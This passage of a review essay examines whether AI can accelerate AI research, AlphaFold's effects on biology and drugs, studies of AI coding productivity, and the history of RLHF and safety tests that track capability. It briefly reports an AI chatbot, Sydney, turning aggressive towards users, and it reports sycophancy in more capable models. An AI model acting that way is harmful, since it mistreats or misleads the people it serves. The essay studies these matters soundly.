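Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition for self-amplifying progress and points out that more money, compute or staff can speed up a company's progress without taking it past the threshold. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose each improvement leads to further progress worth 60% of the original at the company that made it and 50% at its only rival, which learns from it. The total is 110%,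 so progress across the two companies accelerates.

### If AI could do nearly all the research

The 9% estimate describes AI's contribution while people still choose most of the experiments. Tadepalli asks whether progress would accelerate as AI took over more of the work. In his model, acceleration requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of inference compute can produce on those tasks.

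As in GATE, the tasks left to people limit total research. Even unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks would raise the total to only about six times what the human researchers could do alone. If AI could do every task but the company could run only a few copies, total research would rise only a little.

When AI does nearly everything, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which doubles research effort. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of this return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for the growing share of tasks is 3.45, which is also very uncertain. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, which he treats as a sign of how little anyone knows rather than as a precise probability.

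This result is consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback with people still in charge, whereas Tadepalli works out where it would lead as people do less and less. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If experiments and labour are close to perfect complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a company could have millions of AI researchers and still have to wait for experimental results.

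### What companies have reported

AI companies' own figures show that they are rapidly using more AI for research, but most of these figures don't measure progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code could mean more experiments, but it could also mean longer programs or changes that a person would not have bothered to make. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference measures what the company spends on AI labour, which may produce less and less per dollar.

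Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison tests something closer to the skill that matters, though choosing well between options is easier than thinking of good ones. In a METR survey of technical workers more generally, respondents reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

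Anthropic, however, said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This could be true even if its employees' productivity did rise fourfold. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain raises total effort about 1.6-fold, which is not enough to double the pace even at first. In the Jones model, the faster pace then fades as ideas become harder to find, unless effort keeps rising.

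Returns on AI labour also seem to diminish quickly. METR compared people and AI agents in a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement by people cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of a run. The easy improvements may have run out, and finding harder ones may take a kind of judgement that the agents lacked.

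Sunehag (2026) observes in *From Grind to Grasp* that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more total work, because machines do so much of that work. Companies could then move faster while getting less for each dollar, so society would have to weigh the time saved against the rising cost.

### A test on unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI agents as researchers use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program faster, as did Anthropic's attempt to automate safety research. Real researchers must also decide which questions to ask and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. They took the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave these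 questions to AI agents and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results.

Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on a research question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, more money for experiments, and web access, but neither could look up the answer.

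The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The human graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers then repeatedly rejected its drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders later did. Both agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of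 their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables of data with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software. The agent used better data but again failed to contribute anything new. This time it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the best one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. The agents had six days, much less than the months the original authors spent, but they left half their budget unused, so they were probably not short of resources.

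The result may already be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of what a newer one can do, and that only repeated tests show progress. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

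It is unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Much of a company's work is making a known process cheaper, and the agents are already good at parts of that. If such work produces most of the gains, it hardly matters that agents fail to write good conference papers. But if the gains depend on occasional new ideas, and agents can only do the engineering, people still have to find those ideas, which limits how fast everything else can go.

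### What companies could publish

AI companies already have, or could collect, much of the information needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, together with measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes, which would improve the estimate of how fast algorithms are getting better;
- total research spending each year, split between staff, data, experiments and inference, with an index of how the prices of these inputs have changed;
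- the number of researchers and engineers, by seniority and separate from other employees;
- the share of technical advances that AI systems produced, and how well the systems do on real training problems without help;
- results from controlled experiments that measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model.

Companies could also randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips to find out whether people and compute can replace each other. This would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers would be guesses, but research managers have to choose between these options every year.

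Tadepalli's simulations suggest measuring the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency first. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, while knowing all his other inputs combined would remove 24%. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

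## Protein structures, medicines and software: how much benefit follows

Better algorithms and larger training runs help the public only when people use the resulting systems for other work. In two fields, people have used AI long enough for economists to measure some of what followed. Biologists have had AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes since 2021, and programmers have had widely used AI that writes code since 2022.

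### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but experimenters have found the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them.

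Computer scientists spent decades trying to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They tested their programs in a contest called CASP, where entrants predict structures whose experimental results are not yet public (*AlphaFold two years on*, 2024), so a program can't do well by memorising the answers. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of experiments, which surprised most of the field. The public database of its predictions grew from 360,000 structures in 2021 to 214 million a year later.

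AlphaFold learned from data that other people had paid for. Since the 1970s, biologists have deposited about 130,000 unique structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive. Repeating those experiments would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each.

Biologists would have collected these structures anyway, so AlphaFold did not add to their cost. But a funder who wants to repeat its success in a field without such an archive may have to pay for one first.

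### Research after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein studied the effect of AlphaFold's predictions using a catalogue of 570,000 of the more important proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so AlphaFold added little new information about them. It provided the first structures for the rest. Hill and Stein compared how the number of research papers on the two groups changed. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in research funding.

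Basic research on the proteins with newly revealed structures rose by 15–40% relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. The new papers about these proteins were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more credible that AlphaFold caused the increase.

However, a relative increase can occur without any additional research. Suppose biologists publish 100 papers a year on each group, then write ten fewer on the familiar proteins and ten more on the newly revealed ones. The groups now have 90 and 110 papers, a relative increase of 22% for the newly revealed proteins, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein describe the effect as a shift in the direction of research. This could be very valuable if some of the neglected proteins turn out to matter in disease, but it does not show that biology as a whole is moving faster.

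Biologists are determining about as many protein structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold, so it has not yet saved money by making experiments unnecessary. They often use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their experimental data, which makes the work faster and more accurate, especially for proteins unlike any already in the archive. Hill and Stein suggest that experts may prefer to continue the kind of science they trained for. Biologists may also not yet trust the predictions enough to do without experiments.

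Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, seem to find a much larger effect. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than other structural biologists. If AlphaFold had caused all of this, and many biologists used it, the total number of structures should have risen noticeably. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the most productive researchers adopted AlphaFold sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to prevent this by matching researchers on publication history, field, location and work on Covid-19, but they acknowledge that the AlphaFold users may still have been more innovative or better funded.

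Their other estimates are smaller. AlphaFold was associated with 2.5% more publications for individual researchers, 5.1% more for laboratories, and 11.5% more for laboratories that used it in their methods. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and analysis.

### From a structure to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug developers test early on which small molecules attach to the protein they are targeting. Hill and Stein counted such tests in ChEMBL, a database compiled from published research. They found that tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed did not increase relative to tests on other proteins in the three years after its release. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so the true number could have risen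 somewhat.

Hill and Stein's explanation is that more basic research has to come first. A structure can show where a molecule might attach, but biologists also need to know what the protein does in the body and whether blocking it would help a patient.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson examined citations in clinical articles, which are closer to medical use. A paper linked to AlphaFold was about twice as likely as an ordinary structural biology paper to be cited in a clinical article. But they found no significant increase in these citations for the researchers or laboratories using AlphaFold, so scientists may have used it on projects that were already closer to medicine. By early 2025, clinical articles had cited papers that directly built on AlphaFold only 287 times.

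AI can also help design the drug itself, but that doesn't shorten the trials. If patients have to take a drug for 12 weeks before doctors can tell whether it works, they need the same 12 weeks whether a chemist or an AI designed it. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test and approve. If AI cuts the design time to one year, patients get the drug after nine years instead of 12, and even if AI could design it instantly, they would still wait eight.

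AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. If two in ten drugs succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, a company would have to test an average of five drugs for each success instead of ten. Because trials are so expensive, this could save much more money than faster design. It will take years to find out whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often, though, because they have to go through trials first.

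### Twice as many pull requests

Software developers can publish a program without clinical trials, so AI's gains might reach the public sooner in software than in medicine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

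The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. This 2.09-fold rise includes the effects of other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use didn't change. Developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of AI from company-wide events. The main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use reached by April 2026.

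The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods, which compare each AI user only with people who had not yet started, estimate the average gain since adoption at about 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat much of the company's rapid progress in early 2026 as a general change over time instead of a result of AI.

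The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet managers' targets, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the increase. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, which could mean that developers finally had time for old problems or that AI was creating new ones. The study doesn't measure whether customers got a better product.

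Reviewing became the bottleneck, because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company increasingly relied on automated reviews, and the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number rose about ninefold. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But if the code is gradually becoming harder to understand and repair, that might not cause visible problems for years.

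AI itself was fairly cheap. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If AI caused the whole increase, each extra pull request cost about $45 in fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Few companies are likely to do as well, because this one paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. In its older code, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12%, and the true gain could have been zero.

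### From code to apps

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work from lines of code to published programs. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with other developers at the same time would have been less reliable, because many of those developers might have been using AI privately.

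The economists looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, while newer AI agents either work alongside the developer or do a whole task alone. After 21–30 weeks, the average increases were:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside developers | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
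| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases of finished versions | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Demirer and colleagues' main result, which they get by adding the columns together, is that AI raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Comparing commits with releases is a little unfair, because only the commit figure includes agents working alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%. The economists also didn't observe all these gains in the same people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025.

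The percentages also overstate the growth in total output, because the least active developers gained the most. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who write most of the code. If each quarter is weighted by its usual output, total commits rose by about 70%, not 109%.

People who start using a new tool may be about to work harder anyway. To check for this, the economists applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other was associated with a 23% increase, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the result.

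The increases shrink on the way from code to release because people still do much of the later work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the model amounts to

output = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the input from the previous stage, h is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so code and human effort are strong complements. If AI supplied unlimited code and people worked no harder, output at the next stage would rise by only 59%. After five such stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

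That limit applies to AI that only writes code. Agents can already do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests, which helps explain why releases rose more with agents than with autocomplete. As AI takes over more stages of software development, a larger share of the gains could reach the public.

Releases on GitHub don't show whether anyone uses the programs, so the economists also examined four software marketplaces. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps also increased in the Google and Chrome stores, though not on SourceForge, an older site. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. For iPhone apps, the economists had to estimate use from the number of ratings, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during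 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that consumers can't have gained much by switching to apps that suit them better. The evidence against a large gain in total use is strong, but the ratings are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. If 21% of new apps used to reach ten ratings and 14% do now, the number that reach ten still rises when releases grow by more than half. Some of those apps may be much better for the people who use them. The data also exclude programs that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI helps most.

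Other estimates of AI's effect on programming are smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, but raised the number of contributions developers made each quarter by only 3.6%. Most of that code seems to have replaced code that people would have written anyway. This may have saved them time, which a count of contributions wouldn't show.

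It is also unclear how much of the growing gain comes from AI research. Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of it, because the output of early Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model. A study by He and colleagues finds that developers gain more as they use AI more, but it cannot separate the effect of practice from that of better models because both increased at the same time. If practice matters most, companies could get much of the benefit by training people to use the models they already have.

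### Profits and consumers

Company profits have not risen much either. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025 in which 39% of companies reported that AI had increased their operating profit. Most of those companies attributed less than 5% of their operating profit to AI. In a Deloitte study from January 2026, 40% of companies had cut costs with AI, but only 20% had increased their revenue.

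The public can gain a lot from AI even when profits are low. Suppose AI reduces the cost of preparing a tax return from $100 to $80. If only one accountant has the AI, she can keep charging $100 and make $20 more on each return. Once all her competitors have it too, they may all cut their prices to $80. The accountants would then make the same profit as before on less revenue, but their customers would save $20 per return. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a letter from the hospital also benefits, without adding to anyone's revenue.

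Books may be an example of such a gain. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. The average quality fell, but readers could still benefit because some of the extra books appealed to small groups of people. There is much less sign of this in the app stores, where total use has stayed flat. Profits can therefore understate the public benefit, but concluding that the hidden benefit is large would require separate evidence.

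### What else a benefit requires

Some supporters of faster AI development argue that better research does little on its own, and they use MRI scanners as an example. Doubling the world's medical research budget in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the supporting industries did not exist. Most scanners use powerful magnets cooled with liquid helium, for example, which nobody could then produce on a large scale. These supporters think medical AI won't cure cancer by itself for the same reason, since a cure also needs factories, supply chains and hospitals. They expect general AI that could do most human jobs to help with all of these, and so to do far more for health than systems like AlphaFold.

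The MRI example is less clear than it seems, because scientists in 1925 also had yet to detect nuclear magnetic resonance, the physical effect that the scanners use. More money for physics might have brought MRI forward by some years, even though more money for medicine would not have. A funder therefore has to find out which input is missing, and it may not be general economic capacity.

Suppose, for example, that new medicines depend equally on promising drug designs and on the capacity to test them in trials. Using the same elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, 0.25, the number of new medicines would be:

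| Drug designs | Trial capacity | New medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Ten times as many designs produce only 26% more medicines if trial capacity stays the same. Doubling trial capacity produces 21% more medicines when designs are scarce, but twice as many once AI has made designs plentiful. So the better AI becomes at designing drugs, the stronger the case for funding trials. Nobody has measured this elasticity for medicine, and it could be higher if AI predicted a drug's effects well enough for companies to run fewer trials. Extra trial capacity mainly lets companies test more drugs at once, and does less to shorten each trial.

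### General AI, specialised AI or laboratories

General AI has the widest possible benefits, and it might eventually relieve shortages that nobody has thought to fund work on. But companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so a public grant of $100 million would make very little difference. It is also hard to make general AI more useful without making it more dangerous, since an AI that could run a factory or a laboratory without help could do more harm if it pursued the wrong goals.

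A system for one science costs less and usually poses fewer risks of this kind, although some biological tools could help people make weapons. AlphaFold is an unusually favourable example, because biologists already had a precise problem, a large public archive and a fair test of success. A funder should probably look for other fields that have all three and where people want the answers. Biologists had many uses for protein structures, but drug developers seem to have needed other information first.

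Funding trials, data and laboratories is less exciting, and it cannot produce a sudden jump like AlphaFold's. It has some value even if AI progress slows, and may have much more if it doesn't. Software companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends moving resources to the end of the software development process, where people merge, release and maintain programs.

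The best use of an extra dollar depends on how much each option costs, and no study has compared all three. Data may be the easiest to underfund because its benefits can take so long to appear. Biologists had been adding structures to the Protein Data Bank for about 50 years before DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them, and the people who funded the early structures could not have known that they would help train an AI system.

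## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: safety research that also sped up products

A funder worried about AI's dangers could pay only for safety research and leave capability to the companies. This produces differential progress only if the safety research doesn't also make AI much more powerful or profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case where it may have. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI helped develop the method in 2017, and five years later the company used it to build ChatGPT.

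### Training on people's preferences

A language model that has only learned to predict web text doesn't try to help anyone. Given a request for a lentil soup recipe, it may continue with ten more requests for recipes, because some web pages look like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of 40 contractors:

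1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted their rankings.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to judge the answers in this step.

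The reward model turns a difference in scores into a prediction about people:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%, and if it scores two points more, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

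People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so rankings can teach a model more than examples can. But the reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or safe. If the contractors miss a confident mistake and rank the answer highly, the language model learns to make such mistakes more often.

### From video games to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, explains why he worked on it. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought people's judgements were too expensive to train AI on. Christiano wanted to show they weren't, and then move on to harder problems, such as how people could supervise an AI whose work they couldn't check without help. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's judgements from the start instead of simulated ones.

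The method first worked on simulated robots and Atari video games. An early attempt to use it on language models in 2017 didn't look promising, and OpenAI didn't finish its first project applying it to them until 2019. The team then improved the method by using it to train models to summarize text, until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some members began to build it into products. Christiano left in early 2021, about a year before the InstructGPT paper came out.

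The paper's main result was that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the preferred model cost about 1/135 as much to run. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if the researchers gave GPT-3 examples of good answers before each request.

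This comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because most of the test requests came from customers already using an earlier version of it. It also measures how much people like the answers, which is only part of capability. The small model still contained far less knowledge than the large one, but used it more effectively.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarising a document, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. RLHF also made the model worse at some other tasks, including translation, although Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this "alignment tax" by mixing ordinary text prediction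 into the third step.

It is hard to classify these gains as safety or capability. For example, a summary without invented facts is safer, and paying customers also want it.

### Whether RLHF brought AI forward

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued in a comment on Christiano's LessWrong post that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect on AI capability research was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment.

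Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. The public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so a convenient chatbot was bound to surprise people. He thought that training the model to imitate good conversations, the first of the three training steps, would have worked nearly as well.

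OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on answers that people rated highly, then added reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But the first model had already learned from people's ratings, so these comparisons measure the effect of adding reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole. The two models may also have learned from different data.

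Habryka's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its aggression towards users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation alone had produced something no company could sell. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way that other models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka's side seems stronger on one point. A method that looks only modestly better on average could still decide whether a product is fit for release, because a company can lose more from one threatening answer than it gains from a thousand slightly better ones.

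By the end, Habryka and Christiano were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that such an increase would bring very advanced AI one or two weeks sooner, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went disproportionately to the most ambitious research and might have intensified the race.

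These are guesses, but a rough calculation gives similar figures. Christiano thought the public would probably have caught up when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks at most. In the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, moving all spending forward by 15 weeks moves every later milestone forward by the same amount. That is near the top of Habryka's range, and it is an upper limit because some of the spending had already begun. But the limit doesn't hold if GPT-4 would have been unfit for release without RLHF and nobody had a substitute.

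### If others would have done it anyway

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He argued that John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI. Habryka would have found the argument more convincing if companies with no connection to Christiano's circle had also had RLHF teams, but the only other team he knew of, at Anthropic, included many of the same people.

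Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers were to blame for the acceleration. Christiano replied that almost all research just makes things happen sooner, so one has to compare how much sooner the good and bad effects came. RLHF might have arrived a year early and given safety researchers an extra year to study its failures, while advancing AI as a whole by only a few days. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days.

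This answers the dilemma, but someone who discounts the harm because others would soon have caused it also has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

Christiano thought the benefit was still substantial. Researchers could now observe how a basic safety method failed instead of arguing about it in theory, and they gained practice in turning ideas into working systems. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He conceded that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as capable as GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size it needed by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument against his work's value, because the researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on safety problems that small models were good enough to study.

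A safety method can also do harm by making a dangerous system acceptable to its owner. Suppose a company will release an AI system if the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, while society would want it below 0.1%. Research that cuts the chance from 8% to 4% gets the system released, and society's risk rises from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the system regardless, the same research halves the risk. RLHF mostly fixed problems that customers could see, such as rude or useless answers, so it probably did more to make products acceptable than to prevent a catastrophe.

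### Earlier progress and smaller jumps

Christiano also argued that withholding RLHF would have slowed AI only temporarily. People would have kept underestimating language models and investing little in them. Once they realised their mistake, investment would have surged and capability would have jumped. He thought it much better for the first training runs that could transform society to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, and he expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

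Suppose, for example, that no company can pay more than $100 billion for a training run. If the largest run so far cost $1 billion, a sudden rush of money could multiply compute by 100, which would add about 30 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index at the slope estimated earlier. If the largest run had already cost $10 billion, the rush could add only about 15 points. Smaller steps give people more time to notice one new danger before the next arrives. Christiano also believed that most useful safety work would happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study.

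The example assumes that early investment leaves the $100 billion limit unchanged. But early investment also pays for chip factories, trains researchers and creates customers, all of which can raise the limit. The boom since 2022 has not yet used up the room for growth, as the four largest American technology companies have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years. Early progress also gives the safety field less time to recruit and train people. A commenter added that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush when the time came, though companies have found such an agreement very hard to reach. The argument justifies somewhat lowering the estimated harm of RLHF, but nobody has shown that it cancels most of that harm.

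### Safety tests that measure capability

RLHF might be an exception, or safety and capability might usually improve together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by checking whether popular safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, including exams in mathematics, medicine and common sense. After rescaling the results so that every test had the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test results that separated the models most:

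capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

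| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Being confident only when right | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −0.31 |
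| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68. Tests of whether people like a model's answers, which RLHF most directly aims to improve, were in the half that tracked capability. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, but flattery learned from RLHF can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same among models trained without RLHF.

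How researchers score a test can decide which half it falls into. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 90%. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, adds a term equal to the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. It gives the models 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy.

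Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely scores on each new safety test correlate with capability, and that they concentrate on problems that simply making models larger won't solve. They also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

Their correlations are a limited guide because they don't measure how much safety scores rise with capability. If a safety score rose only from 70 to 71 between the weakest model and the strongest, with each more capable model scoring slightly higher, the correlation between rankings would be 1 even though capability had made almost no difference. The researchers mention the "slope" of a safety test, which would naturally mean the size of this rise, but they don't define it in their methods. A reader asked what they meant by it in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a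 summary of the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues.

### Evidence from newer models

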